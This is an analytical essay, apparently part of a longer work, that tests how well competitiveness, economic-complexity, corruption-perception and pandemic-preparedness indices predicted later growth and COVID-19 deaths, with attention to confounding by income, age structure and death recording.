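*Ranking of Countries* (Ochel and Röhn, 2006) reports one of the few published tests of the IMD ranking, and one of the simplest. It plots the 2001 scores of IMD and the Forum against average growth in income per head from 2000 to 2004. The Forum's score, the Growth Competitiveness Index (a predecessor of the Global Competitiveness Index), had a slight positive correlation with growth, which could easily have been chance. Countries with higher IMD scores tended to grow more slowly.

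This is weak evidence against either index. Ochel and Röhn did not adjust for income, and convergence alone could explain why rich, high-scoring countries grew slowly. Their growth period also begins before the scores do and includes the end of the dot-com boom, which they admit may make it unrepresentative. They warn that simple correlations are not a robust test of forecasting ability.

The result is still awkward for the Forum because its economists had used data on past growth to build that index. John McArthur and Jeffrey Sachs tested more than a dozen possible components against growth from 1992 to 2000 in 75 economies. They kept three broad factors linked to growth and used regression results to set the weights. The index therefore fitted the growth of the 1990s partly by design, but its link with growth in the next few years was too weak to detect.

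Petrylė (2016), in *Does the Global Competitiveness Index Demonstrate the Resilience of Countries*, compared index scores with growth in 32 countries (27 European Union members plus Norway, Switzerland, Iceland, the United States and Russia). She plotted 2006 scores against growth in each year from 2008 to 2011, and against average growth during the crisis years of 2008 to 2012 and over the decade to 2015. She also compared 2012 scores with growth from 2013 to 2015. She found little or no relationship in any of these comparisons. The strongest was between 2006 scores and growth in 2008, when countries with higher scores tended to have lower growth.

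Petrylė did find that growth rates in high-scoring countries varied less from year to year between 2006 and 2015, and she concluded that competitive countries resist crises better. This could be useful to a lender, who cares more about avoiding a collapse than about benefiting from a boom. But her graphs do not separate competitiveness from income. Latvia and Lithuania, which were much poorer than Switzerland or Denmark, boomed before the crisis and then lost about a seventh of their output in 2009. Ranking countries by income might have identified the steady growers just as well.

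#### Which comes first, the score or the growth?

Kordalska and Olczyk ran their Granger causality test in both directions, on yearly data for 114 countries from 2006 to 2014, which they divided into five income groups. To test whether the score predicts growth, they used an equation of this form:

growth this year = a + g × past growth + b × past scores + error

If b clearly differs from zero, past scores improve the forecast of growth. Swapping growth and the score in the equation tests whether past growth improves the forecast of the score. Kordalska and Olczyk first checked whether any link existed within an income group, then whether it was the same for every country in the group, and finally which countries had it. Because they had at most nine yearly observations per country, they could look back only one or two years.

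Growth helped to predict the score in 66 per cent of the countries, including 14 of the 15 low-income countries, half of the lower-middle-income countries and 59 per cent of the upper-middle-income ones. This result fits the sceptics' explanation that executives give their country better marks after good years. It also fits the explanation that growth pays for real improvements in roads and schools, although a year or two is a short time for those to happen.

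The score helped to predict growth in fewer groups. With a one-year lag, Kordalska and Olczyk found a link in all 15 low-income countries and in all 31 rich members of the OECD, a club of mostly developed economies. In the middle-income groups, they found it only for China and India. They concluded that the Forum's claim about growth held for poor countries and rich OECD members, and that the Forum should refine the index.

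There are reasons to doubt even this partial success. When Kordalska and Olczyk looked back two years instead of one, the link disappeared in every low-income country except Bangladesh and in every rich OECD member except Germany and the United States. The one-year results also look oddly uniform. The test statistic, which measures how much the score improves the forecast, is 5.35 for both Burundi and Gambia, and 4.06 for Iceland, Luxembourg and Greece. Countries with such different histories should not produce nearly identical results, so many of the positive findings may come from something common to the calculation for each group. Kordalska and Olczyk also summarize their results differently in two places, reporting a strong one-way link from growth to the score in the abstract but a link in both directions at the level of income groups in the conclusion.

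Even with perfect data, the test would cover only the next year or two, when booms and recessions dominate growth. The Forum expects institutions and skills to matter over a longer period.

#### Growth over the next five years

The best evidence for the Forum comes from Antonakakis, Fisera and Tiruneh (2025), in *Beyond Competitiveness*. They followed 62 countries from 2007 to 2019 using a method called local projections. The usual way to forecast five years ahead is to estimate how one year leads to the next and apply that estimate five times, so that any mistake in it compounds. With local projections, researchers estimate a separate equation for each horizon:

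growth from year t to year t + h = a + b × score in year t + controls + error

Setting h to one through five years gives five values of b, which show how growth develops after a country has a higher score.

Antonakakis and colleagues found that a higher Global Competitiveness Index led to higher growth over the following five years. When they repeated the comparison with productivity in place of the score, productivity predicted growth better. This is a problem for using the index to forecast, because an index built to capture the causes of productivity should predict growth better than a productivity figure that economists can calculate from national accounts.

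The index may track growth less closely as countries approach the technological frontier, where they can no longer grow by copying others. Financial development, the quality of institutions and some cultural traits help explain the gap between productivity and competitiveness in advanced economies. The first two are surprising, because the Forum's index already has a pillar for each. Those pillars may separate poor countries from rich ones without distinguishing well among the rich.

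### A head-to-head test with economic complexity

The Economic Complexity Index takes a very different approach, using a country's exports to estimate the productive knowledge its people collectively hold, which nobody can observe directly. Hausmann and colleagues argue that prosperity depends on how much of this knowledge a society has, and that most of it is learned at work rather than from books.

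The calculation starts with a table of which countries export which products. A country counts as an exporter of a product if the product's share of the country's exports exceeds its share of world trade. Countries score higher if they export many products, especially ones that few other countries export. But a country may export a rare product such as diamonds only because it has the mines, so the method also considers what else each product's exporters sell. If they sell little else, the product probably needs little knowledge. The method alternates between countries and products until the scores for both are stable. The index uses no income data or opinion surveys. In the 2011 edition, Japan ranked first, Germany second and Switzerland third.

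Economic complexity correlates with present income about as closely as competitiveness does. Among countries that depend little on natural resources, it accounts for 78 per cent of the variation in income. To forecast growth, Hausmann and colleagues look at countries whose income is higher or lower than their complexity would predict. They argue that India had room to grow because it was more complex than its income suggested, while Greece was richer than its knowledge could support and had kept its income up by borrowing.

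To compare their index with the Forum's, they put both into one growth regression, using ranks because they could not get the Forum's underlying scores. The regression also included initial income, the change in natural resource exports, and a separate constant for each period to account for global booms and slumps. They then removed one ranking at a time and measured how much worse the regression fit the data.

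Adjusted R² measures fit as the share of the variation in growth that an equation accounts for, minus a small penalty for each variable, because any extra variable will improve the fit a little by luck. A ranking's unique variance is how much adjusted R² falls when you remove the ranking. It is the share of the variation that the ranking accounts for and the other variables don't.

| | Five-year periods (101 observations) | Ten-year periods (81 observations) |
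|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² with both rankings | 22.3% | 24.3% |
| Without the complexity ranking | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Without the competitiveness ranking | 16.0% | 23.5% |
| Unique to complexity | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Unique to competitiveness | 6.3% | 0.8% |

Over ten years, complexity explained 15 per cent of the variation in growth that competitiveness did not explain, while competitiveness explained just 1 per cent that complexity did not. The Forum's ranking did better over five years. When the equation included complexity, a country ten places higher in the ranking grew about half a percentage point faster each year, a result unlikely to be chance. Without complexity, the estimate was smaller and could have been chance.

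Hausmann and colleagues made similar comparisons with other measures, and complexity explained growth better each time. Complexity and a companion measure of how easily a country could move into new products accounted for 18.3 per cent of the variation in growth from 1996 to 2008 that the World Bank's six governance indicators did not explain. The six indicators together added 3 per cent. Schooling added about as little over three decades, and the size of the banking system added nothing.

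Hidalgo told The Harvard Crimson (2011) that complexity was "a thousand percent more effective" at predicting growth than education, governance or competitiveness. In the abstract of the first edition, Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues (2011) said it was ten times more accurate than the Global Competitiveness Index. One measure can uniquely explain ten times as much of the variance in growth as another without producing much better forecasts. In the ten-year test, adding complexity to an equation that already contained the Forum's ranking reduced the typical error by about 9 per cent, which is a worthwhile improvement but much smaller than "ten times more accurate" suggests.

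The comparison also had some features that favoured complexity. The people who ran it had invented the complexity index, and they chose the periods and the control variables. Using ranks discarded information about how far apart countries were. The Forum ranked fewer than 50 countries as late as 1995, so the sample is small and leaves out most poor countries.

More fundamentally, the ten-year comparison did not test the Global Competitiveness Index. The Forum introduced that index in 2004, and no ten-year period starting then had finished when the updated Atlas appeared in 2013. The Atlas uses the name for all the Forum's rankings since 1979, but its ten-year result can only describe the older ones. The result is good evidence that the Forum's rankings in general added little to long-range forecasts, but much weaker evidence about the version that governments and investors used for most of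 the 2000s and 2010s.

The regressions are not quite forecasts either. They use the change in natural resource exports during the same period whose growth they are supposed to predict, so nobody could know it in advance. Hausmann and colleagues also estimated the equation on the same decades it describes. In their main growth regression, they left out Liberia for the decade from 1988 and Zimbabwe for the decade from 1998 as extreme outliers. Dropping two observations out of more than 300 is common practice, but someone forecasting Zimbabwe's growth in 1998 would not have known to exclude it.

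### What became of the complexity forecasts

Unlike most index makers, Hausmann and colleagues published forecasts that anyone could later check. The first edition of the Atlas projected growth to 2020 for 128 countries. According to its press release, which dusan (2011) reposted on the website Monoskop, the ten countries with the best prospects for growth in income per head were, in order, China, India, Thailand, Belarus, Moldova, Zimbabwe, Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Panama and Mexico.

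China and India grew fast enough to justify their places in the ranking. From 2009 to 2020, income per head rose by between 6 and 7 per cent a year in China and by about 4 per cent in India, even with the pandemic year included. Moldova also grew quickly. Panama grew quickly until 2019, then lost nearly a fifth of its output in 2020. Thailand, in third place, grew by little more than 2 per cent a year. Zimbabwe rebounded from its earlier collapse until about 2012 and then stagnated.

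The other forecasts were worse. Belarus grew by less than 2 per cent a year and Mexico by about half a per cent. Ukraine's total output was roughly the same in 2020 as in 2009, following Russia's seizure of Crimea and the war in the east. Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Vietnam, none of them in the top ten, all grew faster than India.

The failures deserve more weight than a simple count would give them. China and India had already been growing fast for years, so a forecaster with no theory might have ranked them near the top. In 2011 Hausmann told The Harvard Crimson that the surprises in the list were Belarus, Ukraine and Mexico, whose high rankings were "contrary to most economic models". Complexity gave a different forecast from other methods for these three countries, and all three did badly.

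Ten countries are a small sample, and the top of any list of forecasts will include some countries because the model overrated them. The country pages in OEC's *Atlas of Economic Complexity Part II* allow a few checks further down the list. The Atlas placed Angola second from last, with expected growth of 0.54 per cent a year, and Angola's income per head fell. Australia's forecast of 1.23 per cent was not far off. But the forecasts for Brazil (2.73 per cent) and Argentina (2.61 per cent) were far too high. Brazil's income per head barely grew between 2009 and 2020, and Argentina's fell.

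Some of these errors come from the assumptions behind the projections, not from the index. For the updated edition, Hausmann and colleagues assumed that the common part of world growth would be the same in the 2010s as in the 2000s, and that natural resource exports would stay at their record 2010 levels. Slower world growth would make every forecast too high by a similar amount without changing the order of countries, so it would explain a general overestimate but not Mexico's high rank.

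Supply chains are a plausible explanation for Mexico's place. OEC, a data site that grew out of the Atlas project, points out in *Economic Complexity Economic Growth Forecast (2032)* that a country can export complex goods because it belongs to another country's supply chain. Mexico assembles products for American manufacturers, so its exports may contain a good deal of knowledge held in the United States. OEC now adds patents to the trade data, which, for example, raises Australia's expected growth to 2032 from −0.54 to 1.02 per cent a year and lowers Uganda's from 3.99 to 3.18 per cent.

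A later set of projections also proved too high. Harvard Growth Lab's *New 2025 Global Growth Projections Predict China’s Further Slowdown* ranked India and Uganda joint first, with total output forecast to grow by 7.7 per cent a year. India's actual growth over the decade was nearer 6 per cent and Uganda's nearer 5, although both still grew faster than most countries. Thailand is again near the top of the current list, which runs to 2034, in Harvard University's *Vietnam and China poised to lead global growth*. Each edition will forecast rapid growth for a country that remains less rich than its complexity suggests, even if earlier forecasts for that country were wrong.

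#### Tests on data the models had not used

A list of hits and misses cannot show how well a method works across all countries, so researchers have repeated the growth regressions with newer data. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) covers 1999 to 2009 and 2009 to 2019, so the second decade falls almost entirely after the first edition of the Atlas. Initial income and a constant for each decade explain 9 per cent of the variation in growth. Adding the Economic Complexity Index raises this to 19 per cent, and allowing its effect to depend on income raises it to 23 per cent. The index still helps explain growth, but this regression was also fitted after the fact, and it leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained.

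Researchers have also tested it out of sample. In *Complex Systems and a Computational Social Science Perspective on the Labor Market* (2016), the forecasting errors, measured as a share of average growth, were relatively small over long periods and large over short ones. Forecasts of the next year's growth could miss by 5 percentage points, as much as average growth. Some of the improvement over longer periods would happen with any sensible forecast, because good and bad years partly cancel out.

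The most demanding test is a comparison with professional forecasters. Fitness, a competing measure that also comes from export data, has done well against the International Monetary Fund's five-year forecasts. *Economic Complexity* (2017) reports errors similar to the IMF's, though slightly smaller, using far less data. *A dynamical systems approach to gross domestic product forecasting* (2018) claims an improvement of more than 25 per cent over the IMF with a related method. Supporters of these methods ran both comparisons, but they could not weaken the benchmark by adjusting its equation, because the IMF had made its forecasts independently. No comparable test exists for the Global Competitiveness Index.

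But different ways of computing complexity produce different forecasts. *Improving the Economic Complexity Index* (2017) uses the original index, a corrected version and Fitness to project growth from 2013 to 2033. All three forecast continued growth in China, India, the Philippines and much of Eastern Europe. The corrected version forecasts higher growth than the other two for Peru, Mexico and Mongolia, and lower growth for East Africa.

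The same work also tests whether a country grows faster after its own complexity rises. For the original index and Fitness, the estimated effect is positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results are less encouraging than the comparisons between complex and simple countries for a government that hopes to speed up growth by making its economy more complex.

### How defenders of the competitiveness index can reply

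McArthur and Sachs, whose work shaped the Forum's index of 2001, described its horizon as "roughly a perspective of five years", and in the Atlas test, the Forum's rankings added more over five years than over ten. Both facts weaken the objection that most of these tests are too short. Defenders of the index can still argue that institutions and schools take decades to pay off, so a score that looks useless over three years may prove right over thirty. Another of Ochel and Röhn's comparisons gives this some support, because they found that an index of economic freedom from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, had a clear positive correlation with growth over the 24 years from 1980, though they did not adjust for income there either.

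Crises are a more serious complication. The studies of the Global Competitiveness Index by Petrylė, by Kordalska and Olczyk and by Antonakakis and colleagues all cover the 2008 financial crisis, which began in the United States in the year the Forum ranked it first. A banking collapse can hide the benefits of good schools and courts for years. Giving each period its own constant removes only the part of a crisis that affects all countries equally. OEC makes the same defence of its complexity forecasts, saying that wars and pandemics "tend to balance out over time", but Ukraine's experience shows how long that can take. People who use a score to make decisions also live through crises, so a forecast that works only in calm decades is less useful to them.

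The Forum's defenders might also say that critics are testing the wrong claim, because the index measures the level of productivity a country can sustain, and growth is only a by-product. That is a reasonable aim, but it still implies something about growth. If the score shows the income that a country's institutions and skills can support, a country with a high score for its income should grow faster as it moves towards that level. Hausmann and colleagues make this argument about complexity. If such countries don't grow faster, the likelier explanation is that the scores follow income rather than lead it. A reader who wants to know about productivity can also look it up directly, and Antonakakis and colleagues found it to be the better guide to growth.

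Convergence is so slow, though, that even a perfect score would be of limited use to a forecaster. At the rate that Hausmann and colleagues estimated, a country takes about 60 years to close half the gap between its present income and the income it can support. A country that could support twice its present income would grow only about three quarters of a percentage point faster each year than a similar country with no gap. Even if an index correctly identified that country, a single bad harvest or banking crisis could easily cancel several years of the extra growth.

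## Corruption and pandemic preparedness scores against later outcomes

Governments measure economic growth in broadly the same way, so researchers could check competitiveness scores against a fairly reliable outcome. Corruption and pandemic deaths are harder to measure. People who take bribes hide them, and in 2020 many governments had no means of counting their dead. When a corruption or preparedness index does badly in a test, the error may be in the index or in the outcome data.

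### What goes into a corruption score

In *The ABCs of the CPI*, Transparency International explains that it relies on opinion because corruption usually comes to light only through scandals or prosecutions. A count of convictions would partly measure how hard prosecutors work, so a government that began to pursue crooked officials would make its country look more corrupt.

The 13 sources behind the 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index come from 12 institutions and assess somewhat different things. Analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, grade 131 countries from 0 to 4, based partly on whether ministers misuse public funds and whether companies traditionally pay bribes to win contracts. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, has two experts rate each of 137 countries from 1 to 10 on how rigorously the state prosecutes officials who abuse their positions and how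 well the government contains corruption. Another source is IMD's competitiveness yearbook.

Transparency International puts these ratings on a common scale with a formula much like IMD's:

converted score = 20 × (country's rating − source's baseline average) / source's baseline standard deviation + 45

In the formula, 20 is the standard deviation of the whole index in 2012 and 45 is its average. Suppose a source's ratings averaged 5 in its baseline year, with a standard deviation of 2. A country it now rates 8 is 1.5 standard deviations above that average, so its converted score is 20 × 1.5 + 45 = 75. A country needs ratings from at least three sources to appear in the index.

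The baseline is fixed, so the average score can fall if experts come to think worse of governments everywhere. Scores in the 2025 edition ran from 9 to 89 and averaged 42, which Transparency International calls the lowest average in more than a decade. More than two thirds of countries scored below 50.

The index's sources cover bribery, theft of public money, jobs for relatives and the capture of the state by narrow interests. They also cover red tape, financial disclosure laws for officials, and legal protection for people who report corruption. The last three encourage or discourage corruption but are not corrupt acts, so the score is partly a rating of a country's institutions. The index leaves out tax fraud and citizens' reports of paying bribes.

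### Perceived corruption and growth

Paolo Mauro's *Corruption and Growth* (1995) started much of the statistical research on this subject. Mauro used ratings from the early 1980s that a business information firm had compiled for its clients, and found that countries with more perceived corruption invested less and therefore grew more slowly. Most later studies also link corruption to slower growth, but many tracked countries using editions of the Corruption Perceptions Index from before 2012, whose scores are not comparable from year to year. Gründler and Potrafke point out in *Corruption and Economic Growth* (2019) that the 2011 edition mixed 2010 ratings of African countries with 2011 ratings of Asian countries from a different organisation. A country's score could change between editions because the sources had changed.

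Gründler and Potrafke therefore used only the newer scores, for 175 countries from 2012 to 2018. They reversed the scale so that a higher number meant more corruption, and estimated an equation of this form:

log income this year = b × corruption + g₁ × log income last year + … + g₄ × log income four years ago + country constant + year constant + error

Because each country has its own constant, b depends on whether a country's income is unusually low for that country in years when experts think it unusually corrupt. The researchers found that when perceived corruption was one standard deviation (about 20 points) higher, income per head was 4.1 per cent lower in the short run. In the 2025 edition, 20 points is the gap between the United Kingdom (70) and Georgia (50). Lower income this year also reduces income in later years, so the effect accumulates. To estimate the long-run effect, the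 researchers divided b by 1 − (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄), which is about a quarter here, and got a loss of about 17 per cent.

Hardly any country's score moved by 20 points in those seven years, so the 17 per cent figure extrapolates from small changes to a very large one. The main equation also compares income with the same year's score, so it is not a forecast. Using the previous year's score gave similar results, but that is a forecast of only one year, fitted after the event. Some of the latest income figures were also projections by the International Monetary Fund.

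#### Does opinion follow prosperity?

Perceived corruption has a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of income per head, so income accounts for about half the variation in scores. As with competitiveness scores, growth may be raising the score. It could reduce corruption, for instance by letting the government pay its officials properly, or it could only improve the country's reputation.

Gründler and Potrafke tried to rule out both explanations with an instrumental variable, something related to a country's corruption but not affected by its growth. They used the average score of the other countries in the same part of the continent, which had a correlation of 0.67 with the country's own score. Kenya's growth is unlikely to change what experts think of officials in Uganda, so if Kenya's income is lower when its neighbours are more corrupt, the reason is probably not that Kenyan growth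 improved the scores. Corruption's negative effect on income remained with this method, even after they adjusted for trade and migration. As expected, the effect disappeared when they gave each country the regional average of a randomly chosen place.

This makes it less likely that the link exists only because growth improves the scores, but doesn't rule it out. Neighbouring economies often boom and slump together, so a regional boom could improve the reputation of every government in the region.

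The effect, if real, is not equally useful everywhere. Gründler and Potrafke found it was strongest in autocracies and in countries with ineffective governments, and they could not detect it in countries with well-established democratic institutions. An investor comparing France with Canada would learn little about growth from their corruption scores. How corruption slows growth is also less settled than the link itself. Mauro argued that corruption discourages investment, but Gründler and Potrafke found no effect on national investment rates. In their data, corruption went with less foreign investment and higher inflation.

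### Comparing opinion with missing money

To check whether expert opinion is right, researchers need a measure of corruption that does not depend on opinion or prosecutors. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken obtained one from over 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their figure with the official accounts. The difference was the project's "missing expenditures". When the government audited every project instead of 4 per cent of them, missing expenditures fell by eight percentage points. This is good evidence that the measure captures theft, because honest errors in the engineers' estimates would not shrink when officials expected an audit.

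Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, then compared missing expenditures with villagers' beliefs about corruption. Villagers were more likely to suspect corruption in projects where more money was missing, and they could tell corruption in the road project apart from corruption in the village generally. But their beliefs contained only a little information, partly because officials hid their theft where villagers were least able to see it. Officials stole mostly by charging for materials, such as sand and gravel, that never went into the road, and villagers found this harder to recognise than inflated prices. Their beliefs were also biased, since people in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption although less money was missing there.

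The Corruption Perceptions Index uses the opinions of country experts, not those of villagers like these. The experts know more about ministries and large contracts, but few of them have walked along the road in question. Averaging several sources cancels out some of their individual mistakes, but it does not help if they all miss the same well-hidden theft or share the same prejudice about a country.

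Donchev and Ujhelyi (2014), in *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?*, looked for such shared prejudices by comparing perception indices with surveys that asked people whether an official had recently expected a bribe from them. Experience of bribery only weakly predicted perceived corruption. Rich countries, democracies and countries with Protestant traditions had better reputations than their residents' experience justified, which fits the suspicion that perceptions of corruption partly reflect a country's wealth. However, some of the disagreement may arise because the surveys and the indices measure different kinds of corruption. The surveys cover bribes like those a driver pays to a policeman, but few citizens ever witness a minister steering a contract to a friend.

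A very low score is therefore a reasonable warning to a company that expects to deal with a country's officials. A ten-point difference between a rich country and a poor one is much weaker evidence, since it may come from their reputations. Aid agencies that choose recipients partly by corruption scores risk penalising a poor but fairly honest government.

### The Global Health Security Index and the first months of COVID-19

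In October 2019, two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The first reports of COVID-19 came from Wuhan about two months later. The pandemic was an unusually clean out-of-sample test of the index, because nobody could have adjusted the 2019 scores to fit it.

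The compilers answered 140 questions about each country from public information, and grouped the answers into 34 indicators and six categories. Five categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, the risk environment, covers broader conditions such as political stability, government effectiveness and infrastructure. The United States came first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average was 40.2.

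In early comparisons, the index predicted pandemic outcomes poorly. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 OECD members on recorded cases, recorded deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020, and averaged the four ranks. The correlation with the index ranking was −0.41, so countries that ranked higher on the index tended to do worse. The index's top three, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, came 32nd, 35th and 36th on pandemic performance. New Zealand came first, although the index had placed it 35th in the world.

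One of the four measures, the recovery rate, was clearly faulty. It was 124 per cent for New Zealand and below half of one per cent for the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain and Norway. These differences almost certainly reflect how the countries recorded recoveries, not how many patients got better. A country that tested widely would find more cases, which lowered its rank on the measure of cases. But recorded deaths alone gave much the same impression. The United Kingdom had 495 deaths per million people and the United States 260, compared with about 5 in Slovakia, which the index had placed 52nd. Australia and South Korea, both in the index's top ten, did have very few deaths.

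Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, also included poorer countries and found a positive correlation of 0.31 between index scores and recorded deaths per million up to 1 July. After they adjusted for other characteristics of each country, the score no longer predicted deaths in either direction, but each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a recorded death rate about 10 per cent higher.

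They also tested whether better-prepared countries found their first case sooner, and the index was again of little use. Among countries that reported a case by 20 February 2020, the volume of travel from affected Chinese cities explained most of the variation in how quickly they found it, once the researchers excluded Nepal as an outlier.

Exposure may also explain why the index looked worst in the first months. The virus reached busy, well-connected countries early, and many of them had high scores. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom for longer. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between score and recorded death rate was 0.52. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates. The scores had not changed,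 but later waves had reached countries that the first one had largely spared. Tests of the index in May 2020 therefore partly measured where the virus had arrived first.

### How the count of deaths changes the answer

A COVID-19 death enters a country's records only if somebody tests the patient or examines the body, writes down the cause and sends the record to a national office. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while the countries of sub-Saharan Africa recorded about 9 per cent. The capacities that make this counting possible, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, also raise a country's preparedness score.

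High-scoring countries also tend to be rich, and rich countries tend to have older populations, in which the same number of infections causes far more deaths. An invented example shows how the two problems combine. Countries A and B each have a million people and 1,500 COVID-19 deaths. A has an old population and records deaths accurately, while B has a young population and misses many of them. To adjust for age, suppose that in a reference country the virus killed 1 per cent of people over 65 and 0.05 per cent of everyone else.

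| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Actual deaths | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 75% | 9% |
| Recorded deaths | 1,125 | 135 |
| Deaths expected at the reference country's rates | 2,400 | 880 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.63 | 1.70 |

A's recorded death rate is more than eight times B's, but their actual death rates are the same. After adjusting for age, B's death rate is nearly three times A's.

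*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made both corrections for 183 countries. Instead of recorded COVID-19 deaths, it used the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths, meaning all deaths in 2020 and 2021 beyond the number expected in normal times. This measure includes undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths and deaths that occurred because hospitals were full, and it subtracts any deaths that lockdowns prevented.

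To correct for age, Ledesma and colleagues divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. They call the result, used in the last row of the table, the comparative mortality ratio. The ratios were almost the same when any of 21 other countries replaced the United States as the reference. But all 21 were in Europe, North America or north-east Asia, and the risk of death may rise less steeply with age in poorer countries.

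Before the correction for age, scores had a slight positive correlation with excess death rates (0.11), which could easily have been chance. After the correction, the correlation was −0.39. The link also held after an adjustment for income. Among equally rich countries, those scoring 5 points higher had a ratio 0.21 lower on average (margin of error 0.06 to 0.37), against a worldwide average of 1.79. On these figures, the index adds predictive power beyond income, which few of the tests of competitiveness scores could show. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, whose compilers had already seen much of the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

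The 2024 study separates the two corrections. It covers the first 300 days after each country's first recorded case or death, before vaccines were widely available, and adjusts for income throughout. The table shows the difference in death rates associated with a 10 per cent higher score.

| Measure of deaths after 300 days | Difference for a score 10 per cent higher |
|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 9% more |
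| Estimated total deaths | 1% fewer |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 10% fewer |

The first two differences could be due to chance, and the last is borderline, but each correction moves the result by about ten percentage points. Higher scores appear to go with worse outcomes without the correction for recording, and to be unrelated to outcomes without the correction for age.

The effect of recording follows from simple arithmetic:

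recorded deaths = actual deaths × share of deaths recorded

In the 2024 study, countries with scores 10 per cent higher recorded a share of their deaths that was about 11 per cent higher. If their actual deaths were 1 per cent lower, their recorded deaths should be 10 per cent higher (0.99 × 1.11 = 1.10), which is close to the 9 per cent in the table. A preparedness index will look harmful whenever high scorers improve their recording of harm by more than they reduce the harm. In a test that relies on recorded deaths, a country that spends money on laboratories and death certificates can look worse than one that spends nothing on them. The same bias would arise for AI developers if the more careful ones also reported more of their incidents.

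A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. Random counting errors would tend to cancel out across 183 countries and only weaken the correlation, but these errors move in the same direction as the score. Adding more countries with the same pattern would just make researchers more confident in a wrong result.

### Disputed estimates in the poorest countries

The corrected results depend heavily on whose estimates of deaths are used. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated their 2023 analysis with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization and from *The Economist*, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. A score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.07 higher using the WHO estimates and 0.01 higher using those from *The Economist*, and neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

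The three sets of estimates differ most where there is the least evidence. Many countries in Africa and Asia do not register most deaths, so all three groups use statistical models to fill the gap. For countries with scores below 40, the Seattle institute's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's, which makes the index look like a better predictor when it is tested against the institute's estimates.

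Ledesma and colleagues defend the higher figures. They found that the other two sets of estimates track recorded COVID-19 deaths, which suggests that these estimates include some of the same undercounting. Researchers in Zambia who tested bodies found that the true number of COVID-19 deaths was about ten times the recorded number. These findings are good reasons to distrust low estimates, but they do not show that the high ones are right. If a model estimates missing deaths from country characteristics that resemble the index's indicators, the model itself could create a link between the estimates and the index. Several members of Ledesma's team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index. They reported the unfavourable results openly, but a replication by people with no stake in the index would be more convincing.

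One way around the dispute is to study only countries that register deaths reliably. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries with unbroken monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. They projected each country's deaths from the trend before the pandemic and expressed the excess as a share of the projected number. This partly corrects for age, because an older country has more expected deaths.

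Countries with higher scores had significantly lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Much of the overall link came from differences between the two groups. Advanced economies had a higher average score (57.9, compared with 47.4 for emerging ones) and fewer excess deaths, especially in 2021. Jang and colleagues concluded that such indices may be better at indicating a country's general capacity than at predicting deaths among similar countries.

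This is what the sceptics would expect, but splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few observations and a narrower range of scores in each, so the analysis could miss a modest effect. The 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues suggests there may be one. Among high-income countries alone, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with a 13 per cent lower age-adjusted death rate, though this too could just about be chance. The sample used by Jang and colleagues also leaves out nearly all of the poorest countries, where better laboratories and surveillance might make the most difference.

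### Preparation or good government?

Some parts of the index predicted deaths better than others. In the 2023 study, the risk environment had a correlation of −0.59 with the age-adjusted ratio, much stronger than the overall score's −0.39. One of its components, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60. The risk environment was also the only category whose link with deaths held across all three sets of estimates. The indicators that deal most directly with epidemics had weaker correlations: −0.27 for having an emergency plan, −0.12 for practising the plan, and −0.03 for the ability to run an emergency operation. The last two were too weak to distinguish from chance.

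The index's best predictors of deaths were therefore the indicators least related to disease. Ratings of government effectiveness, which existed long before 2019, could have predicted about as well which countries would cope. There is some evidence for the more specialised indicators, since Jang and colleagues found that early detection was also associated with fewer excess deaths in 2021. Deaths from one virus may also be too narrow a test of them. According to the Public Health Communication Centre in New Zealand, a pre-pandemic analysis found that infectious diseases caused a smaller share of deaths in countries with higher scores, by 4.8 per cent for every 10 points. But rich countries have clean water and childhood vaccines as well as emergency plans, so this result is weak evidence that preparation, rather than general development, made the difference.

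Ledesma and colleagues say the index was never meant to predict how countries would respond in a crisis. They call it "an inventory of the resources and plans available within each nation". That fairly describes most of the indicators, and it helps to explain the US result, which did most to discredit the index. The United States had the highest score in the world, but its age-adjusted ratio was only 41st best among 57 high-income countries. Regulations delayed its tests in the early weeks, and its states followed different policies. Its rank for risk environment, only 30th in the same group, was the better guide.

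## Are changes in rank information or noise?

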